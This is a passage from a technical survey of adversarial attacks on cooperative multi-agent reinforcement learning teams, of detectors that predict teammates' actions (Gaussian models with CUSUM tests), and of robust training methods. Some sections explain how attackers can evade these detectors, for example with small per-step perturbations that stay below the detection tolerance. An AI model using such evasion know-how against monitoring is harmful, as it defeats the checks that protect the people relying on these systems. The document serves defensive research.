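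The results vary widely even among tasks with the same type of action. All four attacks failed on Ant, yet AMI worked well on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot whose compromised agent controls the same number of joints. This qualifies a report by Gleave and colleagues that humanoid players were much more vulnerable than four-legged ones, which they attributed to the larger number of dimensions the opponent could manipulate. In StarCraft, the three earlier attacks reached the same score on a map with three units per side, and Li and colleagues suspect that all three had found the best attack.

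An attacker with one compromised agent probably has more trouble planning a long sequence of actions than handling continuous ones. In the six-agent HalfCheetah, the agent's action is a single number, so an attacker with an accurate critic could search the whole range on a fine grid. The attacker must still find a sequence of these numbers that disrupts the other five joints over hundreds of steps.

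### Attacks since AMI

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places AMI among attacks that spread damage through the responses of unaltered agents. Wolfpack, another such attack, first targets one agent and then the teammates that come to help it. AMI needs full control of a team member, while Wolfpack needs access to each assisting agent it identifies.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues attack a team without controlling any of its members, by adding "neutral" agents that share the environment but take no part in the team's task. Because the team's reward is private, these agents learn from visible signs of failure, such as damage and delay. Another network estimates this learning signal from partial observations. The attack cut the team's win rate from 95 to 8 percent on a StarCraft map with eight units, and the success rate from 100 to 12 percent in a highway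 driving simulator.

The team keeps all its members in this design, so the damage cannot come from losing an ally. Neutral agents can still obstruct the team without misleading it, as when a car blocks a lane. The attack was tested with learning methods for discrete actions, and no later study appears to have extended AMI's experiments on teams with continuous actions.

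## Detecting attacks when actions are continuous

A team that notices an attack early can remove the affected agent or stop relying on it. Every harmful attack on a single agent changes what that agent does, so its teammates can predict its normal actions and watch for deviations. Checking sensor readings instead would miss an attacker who changes motor commands or replaces an agent's whole policy.

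### Predicting a teammate's discrete actions

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a detector for discrete actions. Each agent has one network per teammate. The network is recurrent, so it retains information from earlier time steps. It takes the agent's own observations and outputs a probability for each action on the teammate's list. The agent then scores the action that the teammate actually takes:

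ln( probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action ).

If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three actions score 0, −1.25 and −1.95. The agent averages the scores over recent time steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. If the network assigns all actions equal probability, every action scores 0, so an agent whose network cannot predict the actions raises no alarm.

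A stricter threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. For a detector that gives each episode one suspicion score, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

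On two StarCraft maps, a predator-prey task and level-based foraging, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.873 to 1 against a learned policy controlling one agent and against the observation attack by Lin and colleagues. But in foraging, an attacker with knowledge of the detector did as much harm as an unrestricted one, and the detector caught it only about 20 percent of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for the agents to predict each other, or because the task requires such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behavior ruins it.

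### The cost of dividing actions into levels

A designer could use this detector with continuous actions by dividing each of the d action entries into q levels, but the network would then need qᵈ outputs, one for each combination of levels. The alternative described below predicts a Gaussian distribution and needs only d(d + 3)/2 outputs.

| Action entries | Outputs with 3 levels | Outputs with 20 levels | Outputs for a Gaussian |
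|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 160,000 | 14 |
| 5 | 243 | 3.2 million | 20 |
| 9 | 19,683 | about 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 54 |

Three levels are very coarse. If a command ranges from −1 to 1, the top level covers 0.33 to 1, so the detector cannot distinguish 0.4 from 1. Predicting each entry separately would need only q·d outputs, but it would ignore relationships between entries, such as two motors that normally turn together.

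### A Gaussian prediction

In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) replaced the list of probabilities with a multivariate Gaussian. The recurrent network outputs the mean μ of the teammate's next action and a lower triangular matrix L, the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix Σ = LLᵀ. The covariance matrix describes how much each entry of the action varies and how the entries vary together.

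The network outputs d numbers for the mean and d(d + 1)/2 for L, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. That makes 5 + 15 = 20 outputs for an action with five entries and 9 + 45 = 54 for one with nine. The network outputs L instead of Σ because a covariance matrix must be symmetric and have positive variance in every direction. A matrix filled with arbitrary numbers would rarely meet these conditions, but LLᵀ does whenever the diagonal of L has no zeros.

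The network learns from episodes without attacks. Let y be the prediction error measured in units of the predicted spread, so that Ly = a − μ. Training minimizes the average of

2 Σₖ ln Lₖₖ + ‖y‖².

The first term penalizes wide predictions, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. Because L is triangular, the detector can solve for y one entry at a time without inverting a matrix.

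#### Scoring one action

The normality score is the logarithm of the predicted density at the actual action, divided by the highest density, which is at the mean:

z = ln( f(a) / f(μ) ) = −½‖y‖².

Suppose a teammate has two motors that usually move together, and the rows of L are (0.2, 0) and (0.16, 0.12). Both motor commands then have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8.

If both commands are 0.2 above their predicted means, then y₁ = 0.2/0.2 = 1 and y₂ = (0.2 − 0.16 × 1)/0.12 = 0.33. The score is −½(1 + 0.11), or −0.56. If the first command is 0.2 above its mean and the second 0.2 below, y₁ is still 1, but y₂ = (−0.2 − 0.16)/0.12 = −3, and the score is −5. A detector that treated the two commands as independent would give both actions a score of −1.

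#### The expected score

Kazari and colleagues prove that if the teammate's actions follow the predicted Gaussian, the score −½‖y‖² always has mean −d/2 and variance d/2. In that case, the d entries of y are independent standard normal variables. Each entry's square has mean 1 and variance 2, so ‖y‖² has mean d and variance 2d. Multiplying by −½ multiplies the mean by −½ and the variance by ¼, which gives the stated values.

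The expected score stays the same at every step, even though the predicted action and its spread change, so an attack detector can look for a shift away from that one known value. In the example, the mean score is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score of −5 is four standard deviations below the mean. The independent version's score of −1 equals the mean and would look normal.

#### Adding up the evidence

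A single low score can occur by chance, so the detector accumulates evidence with a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It first standardizes each score,

uₜ = (zₜ + d/2) / √(d/2),

and then updates two sums that start at zero:

c⁻ₜ = max(0, c⁻ₜ₋₁ − uₜ − w),

c⁺ₜ = max(0, c⁺ₜ₋₁ + uₜ − w).

The tolerance w keeps small deviations from adding to the sums. The observer raises an alarm when either sum exceeds its threshold. With w = 0.5 and a threshold of 6, a teammate that keeps moving its motors in opposite directions, as in the second action above, raises c⁻ to 3.5 and then to 7, so the alarm comes at the second step.

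The upper sum detects behavior that matches the prediction too closely. An attacker who always outputs the predicted mean gets a score of 0, which is one standard deviation above the expected value in this example. The upper sum then grows by 0.5 per step and triggers an alarm at the 13th step.

### Results on four tasks

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four PettingZoo tasks:

- Multiwalker, with five walking robots and four action entries each;
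- Tag, a version of the three-predator task with five action entries per agent;
- World Comm, where a team of four chases another agent and the team's leader has nine action entries;
- Pistonball, where ten pistons with one action entry each move up and down to push a ball to the left.

Each attack targeted one agent, using a policy trained to minimize the team's reward, random actions, or a sign-gradient step on the agent's action. An alarm from any teammate counted as a detection. The table compares the Gaussian detector with the 2023 detector, which was adapted by dividing each entry of the action into levels. The damage column compares the reward loss from each attack with the loss from the policy trained to minimize reward.

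| Task and reward without attack | Attack | Reward under attack | Damage | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker, −12.7 | Learned | −107.6 | 100% | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| | Random | −75.6 | 66% | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| | Gradient | −42.7 | 32% | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag, 101.8 | Learned | 64.9 | 100% | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| | Random | 68.1 | 91% | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| | Gradient | 90.4 | 31% | 0.653 | 0.858 |
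| World Comm, 37.6 | Learned | 26.7 | 100% | 0.995 | 0.821 |
| | Random | 30.4 | 66% | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| | Gradient | 34.7 | 27% | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball, 228.6 | Learned | 83.1 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| | Random | 202.1 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| | Gradient | 215.1 | 9% | 0.581 | 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector identified the learned attack almost perfectly in every task, on average within five time steps at a very low false-alarm rate. It also detected attackers trained to avoid it, with AUC values between 0.876 and 0.992, although the attacker with the lowest AUC did 61 percent as much damage as the unrestricted attack.

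The detector also worked with two attacked agents in Multiwalker and Pistonball, where the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.983. If every agent in a team of ten monitors every other agent, the detector needs 90 separate networks. Sharing one network among all observers of an agent reduces that to ten, but the observers must have similar observations. In the experiments, sharing changed the AUC by at most 0.036.

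#### Harmful attacks that the detector often misses

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. The gradient attack in Multiwalker is hard to reconcile with this, since it lowered the reward from −12.7 to −42.7 with a detection AUC of only 0.674. They also call the effect of random actions in World Comm negligible, but those actions did two thirds as much damage as the learned policy, with an AUC of 0.677. In Pistonball, random actions did much less relative damage and were far easier to detect. How easily an attack is detected depends on how predictable the agent normally is, as well as on how much damage the attack does.

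This detector is especially likely to miss small changes to continuous actions. If an attacker adds δ to the actions of an agent that otherwise behaves as predicted, the expected score falls by ½‖L⁻¹δ‖². For one motor with a predicted standard deviation of 0.2, a shift of 0.05 lowers the expected score by only 0.03, or 0.04 standard deviations. This is far below a tolerance of 0.5, so evidence of the attack would hardly accumulate. A shift of 0.5 would lower the expected score by 3.1, a hundred times as much.

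Where the critic has a nonzero slope, halving a small perturbation roughly halves the damage but cuts the change in the detector's expected score to a quarter. An attacker can therefore make a small perturbation at every step and do considerable harm over an episode with little risk of detection.

#### Where dividing actions into levels works better

The detector with levels had a higher AUC against both random and gradient attacks in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues explain the gradient results by arguing that a small shift in an action barely changes a Gaussian score but can move the action across a boundary into a level to which the network assigns a low probability. With 500 episodes per setting, the 0.036 difference for random actions in World Comm could be due to chance, but the 0.205 difference for the gradient attack in Tag is much too large for that.

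The two detectors also differ in how they combine scores, since the detector with levels averages them over a window and the Gaussian detector uses CUSUM. When Kazari and colleagues combined the Gaussian prediction with window averaging, its AUC against random actions was 0.68 in Multiwalker, 0.80 in Tag, 0.55 in World Comm and 0.83 in Pistonball, lower than that of the detector with levels in all four tasks. Against the learned policy, the Gaussian detector with averaging still did better in all four, so its advantage there does not depend on CUSUM.

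A detector that divides actions into levels could also use CUSUM. Its expected score varies with the predicted probabilities, but the detector could calculate that expectation at every step and subtract it from the actual score. In Pistonball, the detector could also use a finer grid, because each action has only one entry and 100 levels would need only 100 outputs.

The same problem affects a test of other distributions against random actions:

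| Prediction | Test | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, full covariance | CUSUM | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, independent entries | CUSUM | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian, full covariance | Window | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Beta | Window | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet | Window | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows differ only in covariance, so they are good evidence that correlations between action entries matter. The Beta and Dirichlet distributions did little better than guessing, but a fair comparison is with the Gaussian under window averaging, whose lead in World Comm was only 0.05.

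CUSUM also depends on a good choice of w. Against random actions in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.85 with w = 0, 0.99 with w = 0.5 and 0.55 with w = 1. The main results use a different w for some tasks, from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag. A defender would have to choose w before knowing the attack and might do worse.

### When the detector's assumptions fail

#### Visible actions

At least one teammate must know each agent's actions. Kazari and colleagues point out that teammates can often infer them from movement, for example when drones observe each other's positions. Inferring four joint commands from a noisy view of a walking robot would be much harder, and errors would make the predictions less precise. Robots could also send each other their commands, but a compromised robot could send false ones.

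Watching for unusual observations is a poor substitute. When agents monitored only their own observations, the detection AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 in Multiwalker and Tag. This method also cannot identify which agent was attacked.

If one alarm is enough to remove an agent, a compromised observer can get an uncompromised teammate removed by raising a false alarm. Kazari and colleagues mention the option of requiring alarms from two or more observers. This would prevent a single compromised observer from getting a teammate removed, but it could delay detection.

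#### A single peak

A Gaussian has one peak, at its mean. Suppose a robot steers around an obstacle on whichever side is free, but its teammate cannot see which side that is. To the teammate, the steering command is equally likely to be −0.6 or 0.6. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, so both normal commands score −0.5, while steering straight into the obstacle scores 0, the highest possible value. The upper sum would grow by at most 0.71 − w per step, which may be too slow to prevent a collision. A detector with three levels would assign almost no probability to the middle one and could react immediately.

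Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian may fit such cases badly and suggest that these cases may need a centralized detector. To support the Gaussian assumption in their own tasks, they compare the average score in normal episodes with −d/2. The values are close, for example −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker and −4.441 against −4.5 in World Comm.

Checking the average score cannot reveal a second peak. In the obstacle example, the average is −0.5, as it would be for a true Gaussian with one action entry. Training pushes the average towards −d/2 whatever the shape of the distribution, because the loss is minimized over the overall scale of L only when ‖y‖² averages d. The variance of the scores would be a better check, because it should be 0.5 for a Gaussian with one action entry but is 0 in the obstacle example.

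#### Independent scores

CUSUM is an optimal test for a change when the samples before and after it are independent and identically distributed, but a real agent's scores may not be. If a teammate cannot see which landmark an agent is heading for, the teammate's predictions of that agent's actions may be wrong in the same direction for many steps. With one action entry and a constant error of two standard deviations, every score is −2, and the lower sum grows by 2.1 − w per step even without an attack. To avoid false alarms, the defender has to raise the threshold, which delays detection.

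The reported AUC values already include this effect because they come from complete simulated episodes. However, the theory gives no false-alarm rate for correlated scores, so a defender has to set the thresholds by simulating normal behavior.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a test with a guarantee that does not require independence. For each agent, the test keeps a running product of ratios, one per step. Each ratio is the probability of the observed action under a suspected deviation divided by its probability under the agent's normal policy. If the agent follows its normal policy, each ratio has an expected value of 1, whatever has happened before. If all n agents follow their normal policies, the chance that any product ever reaches a threshold b is at most n/b. For five agents, a threshold of 500 therefore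 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent.

The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, but a ratio of two probability densities also has an expected value of 1 under the normal policy, so the approach could carry over to continuous actions. The observer must also know the normal policy, which is a harder requirement to meet. If a learned Gaussian model of that policy is slightly wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The product also tends to shrink while an agent behaves normally, which delays the detection of an attack that starts late. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sums cannot fall below zero.

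### Other signals and the source of a failure

Some later detectors use signals other than predictions of teammates' actions. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitor the team's return. They designed their method to detect changes in the task during training, not attacks, and it took about 250 episodes to detect one. *BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for faulty agents in traffic-signal networks, partly by checking whether an agent's learned communication has become unusually sparse.

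An attack can also make loyal agents behave abnormally, so a detector may flag one of them before the agent that caused the problem. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, try to find the source in two stages. The first stage flags whichever agent's policy is the earliest to become unusually sensitive to small changes in its observation. The second works backwards from that agent, using the critic's first and second derivatives to find a teammate whose actions could have amplified the problem. In tests on a landmark-covering task and StarCraft, the method identified the source with 88.2 to 99.4 percent accuracy.

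This method needs access to the agents' policies and a critic, so it is better suited to investigating a failure than to monitoring by teammates. Its second stage works with continuous actions without changes because it only needs derivatives of Q. The first stage sums over a finite list of actions, but for continuous actions a designer could replace that sum with the squared distance between the actor's outputs before and after a small change to the observation.

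## Training teams to withstand worst-case perturbations

Robust training exposes a team to perturbations while it learns, so that the finished policy still works when an attacker applies them. Let J(θ, χ) be the expected return of a team whose actors have parameters θ when an attacker follows the perturbation policy χ. Robust training tries to solve

max over θ of min over χ of J(θ, χ),

where χ has to respect the budget. The inner minimization is the attacker's own problem. Training has to solve it again whenever θ changes, so it can usually afford only a quick, approximate search.

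An approximate search can miss the most harmful perturbation and make a policy look safer than it is. In the earlier example of a critic with a narrow dip, the worst value was −6, but one gradient search stopped at −4. If a second policy has a worst case of −5 and the search finds it, training will prefer the first policy, whose true worst case is lower. When agents choose from short lists of actions, training can avoid this mistake by checking every replacement action. With real-valued actions, an exact answer is available only in special cases. For example, Lutter and colleagues derived a formula for single controllers.

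### A loss that needs a list of actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses guaranteed bounds instead of searching for the worst-case perturbation. Its single-agent method, RADIAL, passes the whole range of possible readings through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a lower and an upper limit for the value of each action. The limits may be wider than necessary, but no perturbation within the budget can push a value outside them.

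For agents that learn Q-values, RADIAL adds the loss

Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + D(y)/2), with D(y) = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y)),

where a is the action taken and y runs over the listed actions. If the upper limit for y stays below the lower limit for a, no allowed attack can make the agent prefer y. Suppose that Q(a) is 5, that another action has value 3, and that a perturbation can move either value by 0.8. The ranges do not overlap, but the loss also demands a margin of 1, so this action contributes 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. An action with value 4.9 overlaps much more but contributes only 0.1 × 1.55, or about 0.16, because taking it by mistake would cost almost nothing.

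Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this loss does not carry over to continuous actions. The sum would become an integral over all actions, which is generally infeasible to compute. Excluding the single action a would not change the integral, so the loss would also penalize a for overlapping with itself. A continuous actor also does not output a separate value for each action, so there are no limits to compare. Its output shifts with almost any change in the reading, so a designer can limit this shift but not eliminate it.

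For continuous actions, the loss is instead based on PPO, and the bounds apply to the mean of the agent's Gaussian policy. Training raises the lowest probability density that an attack could give a sampled action if the action turned out better than expected, and lowers the highest density if it turned out worse. For example, if the action is a motor command of 0.3, the policy's standard deviation is 0.2, and an attack can move the mean between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest density is 1.21 and the highest is 1.99.

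The table gives average rewards on three simulated robots, each controlled by a single agent. The attack changes the action distribution as much as possible within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. SA-PPO is an earlier robust version of PPO.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | RADIAL, no attack | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, attacked | RADIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,635 | 5,252 | 670 | 3,652 | 3,895 |
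| Hopper | 2,741 | 3,738 | 970 | 2,248 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,566 | 4,724 | 1,484 | 4,173 | 4,009 |

Both robust methods helped a lot at this budget. RADIAL's leads over SA-PPO on Walker2D and Hopper are at most about 1.4 standard errors, and RADIAL had roughly twice as many training steps on those robots. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO did better than both at half this budget, so robust training lowered reward there without helping against the weaker attack.

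A designer could apply the PPO loss to each actor in a MAPPO team, but separate limits for each command ignore the links between motors. In the earlier two-motor example, each command could move by 0.35, but the two could not differ by more than 0.1. Separate limits would allow a difference of 0.7, so training would guard against attacks that cannot happen.

### A single gradient step against teammates

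M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, trains each agent as if its teammates were trying to hurt it. Finding their worst actions exactly would take too long, so the method takes one gradient step. When agent i learns, every teammate's action moves by

δⱼ = −α ∇aⱼ Qᵢ(s, a).

Agent i then improves its own action against these perturbed ones. Its critic learns from the target

r + γQᵢ(s′, a′ + δ′),

where a′ contains the next actions and δ′ their perturbations. This critic therefore estimates the return if perturbations continue, so in principle it could recognize the danger in the earlier ledge example.

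The single gradient step changes actions least where the team is best trained. In the beam example, with Q = −(a₁ − a₂)², the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so M3DDPG perturbs nothing and trains exactly as MADDPG would. At (0.1, 0) with α = 0.001, it moves the second robot's action from 0 to −0.0002. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 would move it to −0.05 and more than double the loss.

Guo and colleagues used α = 0.001 when they adapted M3DDPG to a shared critic and perturbed all the next actions together. The critic would need a slope of 50 per unit of action for the step to reach SAJA's limit of 0.05 per command, so the agents probably trained against perturbations far smaller than the ones they later faced.

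### Smoothing the actors

Another approach is to make each actor react less to small changes in its readings. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, add a penalty to each agent's training loss:

R(o) = max D( π(o + δ), π(o) ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

ERNIE's penalty uses D to measure how far an actor's output moves. D is an ordinary distance for deterministic actors such as MADDPG's and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for stochastic ones such as MAPPO's. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require a list of actions or a critic.

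For the earlier linear actor with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.35, the largest shift an attacker can cause. Training can reduce it only by shrinking the weights, which also makes the agent respond less to real changes. For a neural actor, finding the largest shift is a nonconvex problem, and ERNIE approximates the solution with a few gradient steps. As with SAJA's distance term, the gradient is zero at δ = 0, so the search must start from a nonzero perturbation.

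#### Anticipating the attacker's steps

Bukharin and colleagues found that ordinary training with this penalty could be unstable. Their remedy treats the perturbation as a function of the actor's parameters and differentiates through the attacker's steps. The gradient of the penalty becomes

∂R/∂θ + (∂R/∂δ)(∂δ/∂θ),

where ordinary training uses only the first term. In game theory this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) had already applied the idea to robust training.

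Suppose an actor with parameter θ = 1 outputs θo for an observation o. If an attacker adds δ to the observation, the squared change in the output is D = θ²δ², which serves as the penalty. The attacker starts at δ = 0.1 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which raises δ to 0.2. With δ held fixed at 0.2, the gradient of the penalty with respect to θ is 0.08. Including the term for how δ depends on θ doubles the gradient to 0.16, because a smaller θ also shortens the attacker's step.

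The extra term corrects for the attacker's search stopping before it reaches a maximum. At an exact maximum inside the budget, ∂R/∂δ is zero, so the term is zero too. Any entry of δ that projection holds at the limit of an ℓ∞ budget also contributes nothing to the term, because a small change in θ does not move that entry. The published formula for the attacker's steps does not include projection.

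#### What smoothness guarantees

Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy loses little when an attacker perturbs its observations. If a change of size x in the observation changes the action probabilities by at most Lx in total, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return changes by at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000Lε, but two returns cannot differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than 0.01 in total.

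The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions. Like the theorem behind SAJA's loss, it is of little use for deterministic actors such as MADDPG's, because even a tiny shift in their output counts as a total change of 2. A comparable bound holds if the true Q changes by at most L_a per unit of action and the actor's output by at most L_μ per unit of observation. Each perturbed step then lowers Q by at most L_a L_μ ε, and the return falls by at most L_a L_μ ε/(1 − γ). However, L_a can be very large in tasks where a slightly different torque makes a robot fall.

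Another of their theorems shows that smooth environments have smooth, nearly optimal policies. The theorem guarantees less smoothness as the number of joint actions grows. Ant has about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ joint actions when each motor has 20 levels, and infinitely many when actions are continuous.

#### Results and the version for harmful actions

In four particle tasks, teams trained with ERNIE matched or outperformed MADDPG teams at every level of observation noise. M3DDPG also gave some protection, although it was designed to withstand harmful actions. In a traffic-light task with four agents, ERNIE performed better than the baseline when car speeds, traffic flows or the road network changed. Actors with 128 or 256 units per layer were more stable than those with 32 or 64 as test conditions moved further from those in training.

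These tests mostly use noise and changed conditions, not perturbations optimized against the finished team, so they do not establish robustness to attacks.

A second penalty, meant for agents that act harmfully, limits how much the critic's value changes when a few agents change their actions. With discrete actions, the attacker's search tries every action of every agent and selects the most harmful changes. For continuous actions, Bukharin and colleagues suggest limiting the norm of the change and searching with projected gradient ascent. The penalty is risky for an actor-critic team because it can make the critic less sensitive to actions without making the true return less sensitive. In the beam example, a robot's mistake does the same damage whatever the critic predicts, and a less sensitive critic gives the actors a weaker signal to match each other's speed.

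### Training against a learned adversary

Alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA) trains an adversary and the team in turn. While the team is frozen, the adversary learns to perturb the team's observations to minimize the team's reward. Then the team trains on the perturbed observations while receiving its true reward. Each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the adversary can learn attacks that lower the team's reward many steps later.

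PA-AD, described earlier as an attack, can serve as the adversary in the same scheme. Guo and colleagues applied both methods to MADDPG and FACMAC teams. Their version of ATLA uses a MAPPO agent as the adversary.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, train both sides at once. In their method, RMA3C, every agent has its own adversary network. With φ as the adversaries' parameters, each update makes the steps

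θ ← θ + η∇θJ and φ ← φ − η∇φJ.

Such steps can fail even on a problem as simple as J = θφ. The solution is (0, 0), but each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64 percent in 100 steps. If the two sides alternate single steps, they circle the solution without reaching it.

RMA3C nevertheless did well in two cooperative particle tasks. The table shows average rewards under the adversaries that RMA3C had learned, which the other teams also trained with. For comparison, MADDPG scored −389 and −45.8 without perturbations.

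| Task | MADDPG | M3DDPG | MAPPO | RMA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −538 | −516 | −572 | −401 |
| Exchange target | −71.7 | −70.7 | −109.3 | −50.2 |

Under attack, RMA3C performed nearly as well as MADDPG did without perturbations. However, the adversaries learned alongside the RMA3C team, so a new attacker trained after the team's parameters are fixed might find weaknesses that those adversaries missed.

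WALL, a more recent defence, trains teams against the Wolfpack attack described earlier. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that WALL outperformed other robust methods, including ERNIE, with and without attacks. The tests used value-based methods such as VDN and QMIX, in which agents choose from a list of possible actions, so they don't show whether WALL works with continuous actions.

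### When a best robust policy exists

A robust team would ideally have one policy that gives the best worst-case return from every starting state. Han and colleagues show that such a policy may not exist, using a game with two agents, two states and two actions:

- In state 1, the agents earn 1 if they choose the same action, and the game moves to state 2. If they choose different actions, they earn nothing and stay.
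- In state 2, they earn 1 if they choose different actions, and they stay. If they choose the same action, they earn nothing and return to state 1.

The discount factor is 0.99, and an attacker can show either agent the wrong state. The table gives the worst-case return of four policies.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in state 1, differ in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
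| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Match half the time, at random | 50 | 50 |

The first policy would earn 100 without an attack, but the attacker can reverse every choice by showing both agents the wrong state. The other three policies ignore the observations, so the attacker cannot affect them. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions there whatever they observe. Because the attacker can make state 2 look like state 1, they must also choose different actions when they observe state 1, which earns them nothing if they are actually in state 1. Therefore, no single policy is best from both states.

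Han and colleagues also show that a robust Nash equilibrium, where no agent or adversary gains by changing its policy alone, may not exist across all states. They propose maximizing the average worst-case return over the starting states instead. If the game always starts in state 2, the agents should always differ. If the game is equally likely to start in either state, the last three policies in the table all average 50.

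They prove that a best policy in this averaged sense exists if there are finitely many states and actions. A policy is then a finite table of probabilities, and the set of all such tables is closed and bounded. Because of discounting, the return changes continuously with the table, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.

With continuous actions, the return may have no maximum. For example, if the reward equals a motor's speed below 1 but drops to zero at 1 because the motor breaks, then for any speed below 1, a slightly higher speed gives more reward. A team of neural networks has finitely many parameters, so a similar proof that a maximum exists could work if those parameters stay within fixed limits and the worst-case return changes continuously with them, though a fall or collision can break that continuity.

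This gap matters little in practice. If returns are bounded, there is always a policy whose worst-case return is as close as desired to the supremum, even if no policy reaches it. The motor, for example, can run at 0.999. Finding such a policy is the harder task.

### How hard it is to find one

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study the more modest goal of finding an approximate local min-max point, where neither side can gain much by a small move. They show that this is PPAD-complete for smooth functions that are nonconvex for one side and nonconcave for the other. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally fast algorithm for them.

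They also prove that any method relying on function values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially in at least one of four quantities: the dimension, the required precision, and measures of the function's steepness and curvature. Attacking a fixed team is an easier local task, because the number of steps projected gradient descent needs to reach a point where small moves bring almost no improvement grows only polynomially.

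So no fast training method is likely to come with a guarantee for every team and critic. But a particular team may still be easy to train, because the proof relies on specially constructed functions and allows constraints that link the two sides' variables, whereas an attacker's budget normally does not depend on the team's parameters. Even if training reaches a local min-max point, a larger perturbation within the budget might still do serious harm. A designer therefore has to test the trained team with strong attacks, whether or not training converged.

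### Defended teams under SAJA

Guo and colleagues ran such a test with SAJA. The table shows the percentage of reward each team lost with one, two or three victims.

| Team | Reward without attack | 1 victim | 2 victims | 3 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predators, MADDPG | 134.59 | 2.64% | 4.52% | 5.44% |
| with PA-AD | 140.36 | 4.01% | 6.92% | 6.89% |
| with ATLA | 122.34 | 5.06% | 4.69% | 6.96% |
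| with M3DDPG | 136.30 | 3.85% | 6.27% | 6.55% |
| 6 predators, FACMAC | 311.55 | 1.32% | 2.97% | 4.81% |
| with PA-AD | 314.36 | 1.78% | 2.18% | 4.81% |
| with ATLA | 316.32 | 1.77% | 2.70% | 3.19% |

With three predators, the defended teams lost a larger share of their reward in all nine comparisons. Guo and colleagues suggest that robust training gives the actors and the critic better gradients, which SAJA uses to find more harmful perturbations. They point out that random noise in the observations barely affected the defended teams.

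But chance could also explain the differences. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as before, each percentage loss has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between two losses then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the largest difference in the nine comparisons is 2.4 points. All nine also depend on the same measurement of the undefended team without an attack. If that average was too low by chance, every defended team would look worse by comparison. On average across all settings, the defended teams lost 5.7 percent and the undefended team lost 4.2 percent, a difference of about 1.1 standard errors.

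The FACMAC results are inconclusive. The defended teams lost slightly more than the undefended one with one victim, and the same or less with two or three. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to inadequate robust training. Because they also treat larger losses as a sign that training worked, neither result could count against their explanation. A better test would measure the gradients directly, or attack the same teams with a method that does not use them. The explanation would be more convincing if the defended teams lost more only under gradient attacks.

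Percentages also don't measure how well the teams performed. Under SAJA, the PA-AD team still earned 2 to 4 points more than the undefended MADDPG team, and the M3DDPG team earned about the same. The ATLA team earned 12 to 15 points less, mostly because it was 12 points behind before the attack. Each team comes from one training run, and the PA-AD and ATLA teams trained for 4 million steps instead of 2 million, so these differences may not come from the defences.

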